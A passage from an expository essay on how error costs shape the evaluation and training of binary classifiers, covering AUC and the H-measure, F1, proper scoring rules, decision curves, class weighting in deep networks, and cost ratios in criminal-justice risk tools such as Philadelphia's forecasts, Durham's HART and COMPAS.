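Ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by average cost, but with a different set of weights for each model. In A's low-risk group, 30 of 7,950 people have cancer, so a calibrated score for the group is 0.0038. That would be the right threshold at a cost ratio of 264. The group contains 80% of the participants, so the ratio of 264 gets 80% of the weight. The full set of weights is:

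| Risk group | Weight for A | Cost ratio for A | Weight for B | Cost ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 2 | 1% | 5 |
| Medium | 19% | 94 | 20% | 27 |
| Low | 80% | 264 | 79% | 792 |

Hand called this nonsensical, because how bad it is to miss a cancer cannot depend on which model missed it. He compared it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the two numbers to decide who is taller.

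Hand's alternative to AUC, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Let c be the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. This is also the best threshold for calibrated scores. Hand's default weight is 6c(1 − c), which is highest when the two errors are equally bad. The measure is scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Classifier A scores 0.09 and classifier B scores 0.01, whereas AUC ranks them the other way round.

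Hand's default weighting suits cancer screening badly because it puts 69% of its weight on cost ratios between 1/3 and 3, and only 2% on ratios above 10. Hand admitted that his choice was partly arbitrary. He advised researchers who know something about the costs to use their own weights and report the default as well.

### A defence of the AUC

Flach and colleagues rejected Hand's first step. Many users know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They imagined a user who picks a person from the data at random and adopts that person's score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every value of z is equally likely, the expected loss is

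(1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4

The formula is the same for every classifier, so Hand's inconsistency disappears. But even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because the user often picks a bad threshold.

This makes the AUC consistent, but it assumes that the user picks the threshold at random. Someone running a screening programme who thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless colonoscopy would not do that. Hand's objection still holds for anyone who sets the threshold to suit the costs, even imperfectly.

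Flach and colleagues made a stronger criticism of the H-measure, showing that it is a rescaled version of the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve, with c in place of z and Hand's weights in place of equal ones. They thought neither change was better justified than the original. Hand thought a measure of loss had to depend on the base rate, whereas they preferred to combine the base rate with the costs, as z does.

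Both sides accept that the AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. This is useful when a hospital wants to give its intensive care beds to the patients at highest risk but does not yet know how many beds will be free. If the screening programme can refer anyone whose risk is high enough, it must instead choose the level of risk at which to refer.

### F1

F1 is common when positives are rare. Its formula is

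F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, prove that maximising F1, or a related measure, amounts to minimising a set of error costs that depend on the best score the available models can reach.

F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of actual positives and people flagged. Flagging one more person with a probability p of cancer adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is above F1/2. So the best threshold is half the best F1, and the implied cost ratio is (2 − F1) / F1. A's best F1 is 0.40, which implies a ratio of 4, while B's is 0.18, which implies a ratio of about 10. F1 therefore has the same fault that Hand found in the AUC,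 which is that the implied cost of a missed cancer depends on the model.

### Proper scoring rules as averages over cost ratios

Squared error and cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, meaning that predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If 30% of a group have cancer, predicting a probability p for each member gives an expected absolute error of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0 even though the true probability is 0.3.

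In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of yes-or-no decisions at different cost ratios. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Emir Shuford and colleagues had published the underlying integral in 1966, but Schervish recognised what it meant for decisions.

Imagine one doctor for every threshold c between 0 and 1. Each doctor refers a patient if the predicted risk p is above c, and pays 1 − c for a missed cancer or c for a needless colonoscopy. The loss is the total that the doctors pay, with a weight w(c) on each:

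- For a patient with cancer, it is the integral of w(c) × (1 − c) from p to 1.
- For a patient without cancer, it is the integral of w(c) × c from 0 to p.

With a constant weight of 2 on every value of c, a cancer patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 contributes 0.7², or 0.49, which is the squared error. The Brier score averages these squared errors, so it weights every value of c equally. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the same patient contributes −ln(0.30), or 1.20, which is the cross-entropy, or log loss. The 0-1 loss puts all the weight on c = 0.5.

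An "unweighted" loss still assigns weights to cost ratios, whether a team uses it to train a model or to judge one. The Brier score puts half its weight on ratios below 1, where a needless colonoscopy is worse than a missed cancer, and only 9% on ratios above 10. Log loss gives equal weight to the ratios from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000, and to the reciprocals of those ranges. Few doctors would choose either set of weights for cancer screening, although both losses avoid the inconsistency in the AUC because their weights are the same for every model.

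### Net benefit and decision curves

Medicine also has a tradition of setting thresholds from costs. In the 1970s the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a treatment threshold with the same formula as in the screening example. The harm of treating a healthy person replaces the cost of a false positive, and the benefit of treating a sick one replaces the cost of a false negative. Anders Ångström had used a similar model for weather warnings in 1922, comparing the cost of taking precautions with the loss from an unexpected storm.

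In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the treatment threshold into a way of comparing models. For a threshold t and a sample of n people, net benefit is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts false positives into the units of true positives. At a cost ratio of 10, t is 1/11 and the factor is 1/10. With calibrated scores, both models would refer only their high-risk groups at this threshold. A finds 50 cancers and refers 99 healthy people, so its net benefit is 0.0050 − 0.0099/10, or 0.0040. That is as good as finding 40 cancers per 10,000 participants with no needless colonoscopies. The net benefit is 0.0010 for B, 0 for referring nobody, and −0.089 for referring everyone.

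A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. At a threshold of 1%, or a ratio of 99, the doctor would also refer both models' medium-risk groups, and B would have a higher net benefit than A, 0.0070 compared with 0.0050. The doctor only has to look at the part of the chart that covers reasonable thresholds.

In 2017 Vickers and two colleagues used the same reasoning to criticise the Brier score, which includes thresholds that no clinician would consider. *A Consequentialist Critique* accepts the criticism but proposes averaging over only a plausible range of thresholds. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the method replaces any prediction below 5% with 5% and any above 20% with 20%. It then calculates the Brier score and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment. Experts have to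 supply only the two ends of the range, which is easier than choosing the shape of a weight function such as Hand's.

The paper tests this on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, for which published risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. It compares two logistic regressions, an ordinary XGBoost model and an XGBoost model adapted to a 2% threshold. Over all thresholds, the adapted model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose its model by the ordinary Brier score, which covers all thresholds, would have rejected the one that did best at the thresholds the hospital might use.

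Flores and colleagues, largely the same team, address uncertainty about the base rate instead in their paper on clinical priorities, because hospitals with different patients may use the same model. They fix the cost ratio, then average the net benefit over a range of base rates. They also analysed predictions of death in a public dataset of intensive care patients. The AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration. The researchers warned that the sample was too small to support general conclusions.

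Few machine-learning researchers report measures of this kind. *A Consequentialist Critique* used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among the papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported the AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules for evaluation. A stronger model's classifications showed the same pattern, though people checked only a handful of papers by hand. The stronger model also classified the decisions in these papers as overwhelmingly independent of one another, with no fixed number of places to fill, which is where the AUC is hardest to justify.

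## Whether error costs belong in training or in the decision afterwards

A team that has settled on a cost ratio can use it in two places. It can train a model with plain cross-entropy, make sure the probabilities are calibrated, and then act on every case whose probability is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). Or it can put the costs into training, by minimising

−Σ c_i × ln(p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gives to the true answer for example i, and c_i is the cost of getting that example wrong. The team then acts on every score above 0.5. Elkan generally recommended the first procedure. Anyone who uses class weights to reflect costs is following the second.

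In an ideal case, including error costs in training leads to the same decisions as applying them afterwards. In the bowel screening programme, for example, giving cancer cases a weight of 10 led to the same referrals as lowering the threshold to 1/11.

This requires a model that can represent the true risk of every group, and enough data to estimate those risks. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that if the model can represent the true risks, moving the threshold gives the lowest possible cost at every cost ratio as the data grow without limit. Real models rarely meet either condition, and the dispute is about which procedure works better when they don't.

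### A model that cannot be right everywhere

The best argument for weighting is that a limited model has to make errors somewhere, and the costs can determine where. Dmochowski and colleagues showed this with an artificial example whose two measurements can be thought of as blood markers. Marker 1 averages 0.5 in sick people and 0 in healthy people, and varies more among the sick. Marker 2 averages 0 in sick people and 0.5 in healthy people, and varies more among the healthy. The ideal boundary between the groups is a curve, but the model is limited to a straight line.

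Unweighted training produces a line that gives both markers equal importance. Changing the threshold moves this line across the chart without changing its slope. If the two errors are equally bad and half of the people are sick, the line is a good choice. It misclassifies 34% of people, compared with 37% for the best rule that uses marker 1 alone.

Suppose false alarms are so costly that the clinic can accept them in only 1% of healthy people. The equal-importance line catches about 7% of the sick, while marker 1 alone catches about 13%, because very high values of marker 1 are rare in healthy people. If misses are the costly error, marker 2 is the better guide. The best lines at these two extremes are at right angles to each other, and a team can't find either by only moving the threshold.

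Training directly on the total cost is difficult, because the cost stays constant as the line moves and then jumps when the line passes a person. Dmochowski and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by assigning each example a cost of c × (1 − p), where p is again the probability of the true answer. This smoothed cost can have many low points, so they restarted the search 100 times from random positions. Weighted cross-entropy doesn't have this problem for a linear model. They also proved that weighted cross-entropy is never below the smoothed cost, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on that cost.

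How tightly cross-entropy bounds the smoothed cost from above depends on the example, although the bound has been described as tight. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, the smoothed cost is 0.10 and the cross-entropy is 0.105. If the probability is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 4.61. Weighted cross-entropy can therefore give a lot of influence over training to a few examples that the model will get wrong anyway.

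On real data, the gains depended on the size of the dataset. On two datasets with 306 and 748 records, putting costs into training made little difference. On two with about 19,000 and 33,000 records, training on the smoothed cost did visibly better than moving the threshold. In the artificial example with 10,000 training examples, however, moving the threshold came close to the best straight line, because the people it misclassified were mostly those with low error costs.

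Dmochowski and colleagues also used records of 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, where the profit or loss differed from loan to loan. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, weighted training 19.8 and the smoothed cost 21.2. The standard errors were 18.1, 14.7 and 11.9, about as large as the gaps between the averages. A sign test found both cost-based methods significantly better than moving the threshold, but this test counts how often one method beats another, not by how much. The bank would care more about the averages, which are very uncertain.

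They concluded that weighted training is generally preferable to using a richer model and then moving the threshold. A rich model needs a lot of data, they argued, and the relevant count is often the number of costly examples. One of their datasets had 41,438 recordings of brain activity, but only 830 were positive. They acknowledged that having few costly examples is also a problem for weighting, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate training and lead to overfitting.

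### Training for the decision

Many decisions are more complicated than a yes or no. A delivery company, for example, might predict the travel time on every road and then use a separate program to find the fastest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, pointed out that the usual training loss for such predictions does not reflect the route-finding problem. They proposed measuring a prediction by the true cost of the decision it leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision. Researchers call this approach decision-focused learning.

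Here is a simple example with two routes, in minutes:

| | Route A | Route B | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 30 | 34 | | | |
| First model | 60 | 61 | 1,629 | A | 0 |
| Second model | 33 | 32 | 13 | B | 4 |

The second model is far more accurate, but the first leads to the better route. The first model is still useless for telling customers when to expect their parcels, so training a model for one decision can make its predictions unfit for other purposes.

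The new loss is also hard to minimise. If the second model's prediction for route A fell from 33 minutes to 32.1, the company would still lose 4 minutes, but at 31.9 it would lose none. Most training methods need a loss that changes gradually. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) notes that direct minimisation may be intractable even for linear models, so researchers use smoother substitutes.

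The review *Data Analytics in Operations Management* (2019) reports that Elmachtoub and Grigas's approach led to better decisions than the traditional one in finding shortest paths, assigning tasks and choosing investments. However, such methods can take a lot of computation, because they often have to solve the decision problem repeatedly during training, as Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, add that a statistical benefit is difficult to prove, and cite studies that look for one where the model cannot represent the truth. Dmochowski and colleagues had identified the same condition for weighting.

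Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, tested whether using error costs in training improves yes-or-no decisions. In their nine real datasets, the cost of an error could differ from case to case, as it does for card payments. They trained models with and without costs and combined each approach with several ways of setting the decision threshold. How the threshold was set generally mattered more than the training loss. Using costs only in the decision was generally more effective than using them only in training or in both.

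Using the costs twice did not help, probably in part because training with costs had already changed the scores, as class weighting does. One of the losses that Vanderschueren and colleagues describe is the expected cost of acting on the prediction, which is the same as the smoothed cost above if correct decisions cost nothing. For a person with a 12% cancer risk and a cost ratio of 10, it equals 1.2 − 0.32p, where p is the predicted probability of cancer. This is lowest at p = 1, so training pushes the score towards 1 instead of 0.12, and a threshold set afterwards is no longer applied to a real probability.

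They also noted that researchers often compare a new cost-sensitive method only with one that ignores costs. Such a comparison can show that costs are worth using, but not that they belong in training.

### Costs that change after training

Like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, two hospitals that disagree about how bad a needless colonoscopy is can use the same probabilities and choose their own thresholds. With weighted training, each hospital would need its own model, and would need a new one whenever its view changed.

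Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a software company, uses the 284,807 card payments from the scikit-learn example but with different costs. Approving a legitimate payment of x euros earns 0.02x, approving a fraudulent one loses x + 20, refusing a legitimate one loses 10, and refusing a fraudulent one costs nothing. The operator should therefore refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

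(10 + 0.02x) / (30 + 1.02x)

If the operator later decides that annoying a good customer costs €20 instead of €10, the threshold for a €100 payment rises from 9% to 17%, and nobody has to retrain the model.

On the test half of the data, approving every payment earned €216,525 and using a threshold of 0.5 earned €235,235. Setting a separate threshold for each payment earned €237,032, which rose to €238,588 after Probabl recalibrated the model. But a single threshold of 0.03, tuned on the training data, earned €238,123. The test half contained only 246 frauds, so the differences among the last three results could easily be chance, and Probabl says they need confirming.

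### Why weights fade in deep networks

The argument for weighting assumes that the model must trade errors on one class against errors on another. Large neural networks often face no such trade-off, because they can classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights then gradually stop having any effect.

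The simplest case has two training examples, a healthy person with a stool reading of 2 and a cancer patient with a reading of 4. The model is a logistic curve with steepness s and a boundary at b, where the predicted probability is 0.5. Any boundary between 2 and 4 classifies both people correctly. With the boundary in that range, a steeper curve always gives a lower cross-entropy, because both predictions become more confident. Training therefore keeps making the curve steeper.

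Now give the cancer patient a weight of w. When s is large, the boundary with the lowest weighted loss is approximately

b = 3 − ln(w) / (2s)

The weight moves the boundary towards the healthy person, so the model flags more people, but the shift shrinks as the curve gets steeper. With a weight of 10, the best boundary is 2.33 at a steepness of 2, 2.77 at 5 and 2.98 at 50. As the steepness keeps increasing, the boundary approaches the midpoint between the two people, whatever the weight.

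With more data, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss, and the boundary ends up as far from them as possible. Its final position depends on where the examples are, not on how heavily each is weighted. Earlier researchers had proved this for linear models, and Byrd and Lipton tested whether it holds for ordinary deep networks.

They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the two. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is inflated because it compares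 majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks. Even so, very large changes in the weights made little difference by the end of training.

The effect of the weights still faded when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images. The true classes then overlapped, but the network could still fit every training label. The same happened with BERT, a language model they trained to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning.

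Some common techniques restore part of the effect. L2 regularisation penalises large internal numbers, which keeps the curve from becoming very steep, and stopping training early does the same. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't penalise large numbers and didn't help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

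In the example with two people, a weight of 10 puts the boundary at 2.77 or 2.98, depending on how steep a curve the penalty allows. The effect of the weight, which the designer thinks expresses the harm of a missed cancer, therefore depends on a penalty setting that most people choose for other reasons.

Deleting examples from one class did change the predictions, because it changed where the training examples were. Weighting the remaining examples to compensate did not undo the change. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally why the effect of weights fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is limited in length, the benefit of weighting depends partly on how the weights affect the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

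Weights may still matter in practice, because people usually train BERT for three or four passes through the data, and its predictions took more than 100 to settle under the most extreme weights. The finding also doesn't clearly favour moving the threshold. A network that keeps getting steeper becomes overconfident, so its probabilities need correcting on fresh data before anyone applies a threshold to them.

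### Choosing and learning

Byrd and Lipton found that weights can lose their effect. Autor and colleagues argue that weights can also do harm while they still have an effect. They tested the belief that a model trained on someone's actual priorities will perform better when judged by those priorities, which they call the aligned learning premise.

They divide the model's task into two parts. Learning means working out from an X-ray how likely each disease is. Choosing means deciding what to report, given those probabilities. A network need not work in two separate steps, but the division allows them to calculate what the weights do to each part. If q_y is the probability of disease y and w_y is its weight, the report that minimises weighted cross-entropy is

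p_y = w_y × q_y / (w_1 × q_1 + w_2 × q_2 + … + w_m × q_m)

where m is the number of classes. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of pneumonia, a 15% chance of an enlarged heart and an 80% chance of neither, and pneumonia has a weight of 99. The best report is 83.9% for pneumonia, 2.5% for an enlarged heart and 13.6% for neither.

Weighting therefore leads to the right decisions, but it makes learning harder. If the chance of pneumonia were 50%, the model's output would be 99%, not very different from 83.9%. Once the weights have inflated nearly every score, a better estimate of the real probability barely changes the loss. Since training works only by reducing the loss, it then does little to improve those estimates.

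The table shows how much the average loss falls when a model with two classes learns to split a group of patients into two equal halves. The weights are scaled to average 1:

| Average risk | What the model learns | Fall in loss, unweighted | Fall in loss, weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Half have a 10% risk and half 50% | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| 1% | Half have a 0.2% risk and half 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

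Weighting removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit in the first group and slightly increases it in the second. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and say that weighted training might therefore be best where early learning is very easy.

Only the second group matters for the decision. At a cost ratio of 99 the threshold is 1%, so a doctor would treat everyone in the first group whatever the model learned about them. The theory alone therefore does not show that weighting leads to worse decisions. Weighting might do so if learning to tell a 10% risk from a 50% risk gives a network features that also help at low risks. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

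Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the formula above. For the chest X-rays, they trained a 121-layer network on the 91,324 single-label images in a public collection. For everyday photographs, they trained a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class, but in one they weighted each X-ray class by how rare it was. They ran every test five times.

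The table gives the averages. A lower weighted loss is better, and so is a higher classification utility, which is a weighted score for correct answers:

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
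| Infiltration (a cloudy area) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had a lower average loss than weighted training in every test, even though weighted training was minimising that loss. In every test except infiltration, the worst run of later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The differences in utility were much smaller, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they were zero. Many of the improved probabilities were evidently too far from a decision boundary for the improvement to change the diagnosis.

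There are other reasons for caution. Autor and colleagues reported each run at its best point in training, which they chose using the test data. A real team cannot do this. The choice favours both methods, and for pneumonia later adjustment was ahead after every pass in every run. All the single-class tests used a ratio of 99, so they are weak evidence about a ratio of 5. The results also come from problems with many classes. Earlier work on pneumonia alone, by three of the four economists, found effects that were statistically significant but economically small.

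Overfitting could also explain part of the result. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of the X-rays, or roughly 200 training images, and a weight of 99 makes training depend heavily on them, as Dmochowski and colleagues had warned. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has as many images of cats as of any other class, and adjusting decisions after training also worked better there. The experiments measured the models' performance, so they cannot separate the effect of weaker incentives to learn from that of noisier training.

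### When each procedure is the better choice

Weighting the training loss makes most sense for a simple model with one fixed use. Suppose a factory has thousands of past records of an expensive fault, a cost ratio that is unlikely to change, and a cheap sensor that can run only a linear rule. The rule cannot be accurate everywhere, so it should be accurate where errors are expensive, and nobody needs its score to be a probability.

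Adjusting the decision afterwards is better when the model is flexible and either several people will use its predictions or the error costs may change. A hospital's pneumonia model, for example, might serve an emergency department, a clinic and a research team, each with a different cost ratio. Clinical studies of class imbalance also support this approach, since balancing the classes rarely improved how well models ranked patients and usually made their predicted probabilities less accurate. But the hospital first needs to check the model's calibration on its own patients. If the probabilities are poor and there is too little data to correct them, a threshold tuned directly on cost is safer than one calculated from the formula.

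A class weight is an unreliable way to express a cost ratio for a deep network that fits its training data perfectly. The team can stop training early or add a penalty, but it should then measure the ratio the finished model implies.

When a moderately limited model has one main use, the theory does not show which procedure is better, so the team should try both on held-out data. It should tune the threshold for both models before comparing their costs. If it leaves the unweighted model's threshold at 0.5, it may credit the weights with savings that a different threshold would have produced without retraining.

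## Choosing a cost ratio in criminal-justice forecasting

People who dispute where to put error costs assume that somebody has already decided what those costs are. In many of the studies so far, researchers made up the cost ratio or took it from the class sizes. Criminal justice is one of the few fields where researchers asked public officials to state the ratio as a number.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

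In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it predict which of its clients would commit murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people. A typical officer had 150 to 200 clients, most of whom got little more than a monthly meeting. The department wanted to move the most dangerous clients into a special unit where each officer would have fewer than 20 and could offer services such as therapy and job training.

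Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe the model in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*. They had records of more than 66,000 cases and counted a case as positive if the person was charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Of the 30,000 training cases, 322 (1.1%) were positive.

They used a random forest, in which hundreds of trees vote on each person. Each tree learns from its own random sample of cases and can draw on only a few randomly chosen predictors at each question.

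Before building the model, the researchers asked officials how bad each error would be. The officials thought missing a future killer would be very serious. They were not very worried about false positives, because the main loss was the cost of extra services, which might help the person anyway. When pressed for a number, they broadly agreed that a false negative was about ten times as bad as a false positive.

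The researchers built this ratio in with the altered priors that CART had used in 1984. Each tree's sample contained a larger share of people charged with murder than the real population did, so the trees voted "murder" more readily. The researchers adjusted the shares by trial and error until the forest produced about ten false positives for every false negative:

| | Training cases | Test cases |
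|---|---|---|
| Charged and flagged | 137 | 147 |
| Charged but missed | 185 | 198 |
| Flagged but not charged | 1,764 | 2,193 |
| False positives per false negative | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| False positives per correct flag | 12.9 | 14.9 |

But a ratio of error counts is not a cost ratio. If missing a killer is ten times as bad as flagging someone needlessly, the department should flag people whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. Only 6.3% of the people the forest flagged in the test data were later charged. At the officials' ten-to-one ratio, the forest's errors on the test cases cost 4,173 units, while flagging nobody would have cost 3,450. The forecasts are worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

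The officials may well have believed it was, since they saw little harm in a false positive. But nobody seems to have asked them about the trade of 15 needless referrals for each killer identified. The calculation also assumes that the special unit prevents the murders it is warned about. Berk and colleagues said this was unknown and proposed randomised trials to find out. If the unit prevented only one in five of those murders, each correct flag would be worth a fifth as much.

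They also compared the forest with logistic regression, which flagged only two people in the training data and missed 321 of the 322 positives. They concluded that standard methods struggle with rare events and complicated patterns. However, the regression flagged so few people that they evidently used the usual threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of the 322, so the comparison exaggerates the forest's advantage.

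### How the ratio became 2.6

After a first attempt with the murder model, the department used a broader forecast for every new case from 2009. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes this forecast, which sorted people into three groups by the charges they were predicted to face within two years. High risk meant a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime, moderate risk meant a charge for a lesser offence, and low risk meant no charge.

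Officials again began with a ratio of ten. The model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, since it had enough staff to treat only about 15% of its cases as high-risk. After several more attempts, they settled on a model with 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives among about 120,000 past cases. Barnes and Hyatt divided the first number by the second and reported that the department considered a false negative about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive.

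Officials had run out of staff, and this probably explains the change better than the idea that they had come to think a missed violent offender was only a quarter as bad as they had first said. A shortage of colonoscopies affected the threshold for bowel screening in England in a similar way. Barnes and Hyatt say that the ratio reflected both public safety and manageable caseloads. They also explain that the department could have predicted offences over five years instead of two. But the high-risk group would then have been so large that the model would have had to make more misses than false alarms, which officials found unacceptable.

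The agreed balance may not have held in practice. In the data used to build the final model, the forest identified 61% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, but in a separate set of cases from 2001 it identified 35%. If serious offences were as common in 2001 as in the original data, there were about 1.8 false positives per miss, not 2.6. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that slight differences between the two samples explain the drop. Another possible reason is that the first test held out cases rather than people. More than a third of the offenders had several cases, so a tree could learn from one of a person's cases and then be tested on another.

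In the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), Barnes insisted that an agency's leaders, not its statisticians, must choose the balance of errors, because the leaders have to live with the consequences. That is better than accepting a software default, though the two kinds of error do not affect leaders equally. Someone who spends two years under needless supervision rarely makes the news. But Berk and colleagues note that judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to crimes by people under supervision since 1988, when the case of one such offender, Willie Horton, became an issue in the presidential election.

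### Dangerous and cautious errors in Durham

Barnes later helped Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, to build a similar forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. It used the same three risk groups and a two-year horizon, but made its forecast just after an arrest, when a custody officer decides what to do with the suspect. People in the moderate group, but not those in the high-risk group, could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

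*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) calls an underestimate of someone's risk a dangerous error and an overestimate a cautious one. The police force assigned a higher cost to dangerous errors, so its random forest model made fewer of them and more cautious ones. Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016). Overall accuracy was about 63%. Urwin reported a 2% rate for the worst error, a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence.

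"Cautious" describes these errors from the police's point of view. A suspect wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance to avoid prosecution and a criminal record. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, the force used HART to assess 12,200 people, some of them several times, and 3,292 of the assessments came out as high risk. The force has not said how many of those people it prosecuted.

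Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, also objected to the data HART used, which included postcodes and commercial neighbourhood profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage". If police patrol high-risk postcodes more, they make more arrests there, and a model trained on those arrests will rate the postcodes as even riskier. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reports that the force was removing some of the postcode information.

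Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, proposed that police be allowed to use unproven algorithms, but only in a controlled and time-limited way, and offered a checklist called ALGO-CARE for deciding when. They also thought that algorithms should not be used at all for some decisions.

A later trial compared HART's forecasts with those of custody officers for the same suspects. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2% (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). Random guesses among the three groups would be right only a third of the time, although Fair Trials called the result no better than flipping a coin. Accuracy is also a poor test of HART because its designers built it to make extra errors of one kind. A fairer test would weight both HART's and the officers' errors by the force's own error costs.

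According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because it took too many resources to keep the model up to date and meet legal and ethical requirements. Fair Trials says Durham used it until 2021.

### COMPAS, where nobody had stated a ratio

COMPAS, a commercial tool from the American company Northpointe, became far better known than either of these. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 by ranking their estimated risk against a reference group. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, so the cutoff is based on rank and does not depend on anyone's view of how bad each error is.

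In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. These are its figures for general reoffending within two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
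| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high rating, and among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have a low one. Northpointe replied that July with the last row, the tool's predictive value. A given rating meant roughly the same risk for both groups, which matters to a judge who sees the rating before knowing who will reoffend.

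Both sides calculated correctly, but neither could point to a court or county that had said how many needless detentions were as bad as one missed reoffender. Inferring a cost ratio from the error counts, as in Philadelphia, would be misleading here. There were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, a ratio of 1.5, and 349 and 461 among white defendants, a ratio of 0.8. A single threshold usually produces this pattern when one group has a higher base rate, so the ratios are not good evidence that the tool was designed to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm for black defendants and less bad for white defendants.

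### Why the error rates could not all be equal

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If b is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then for any group

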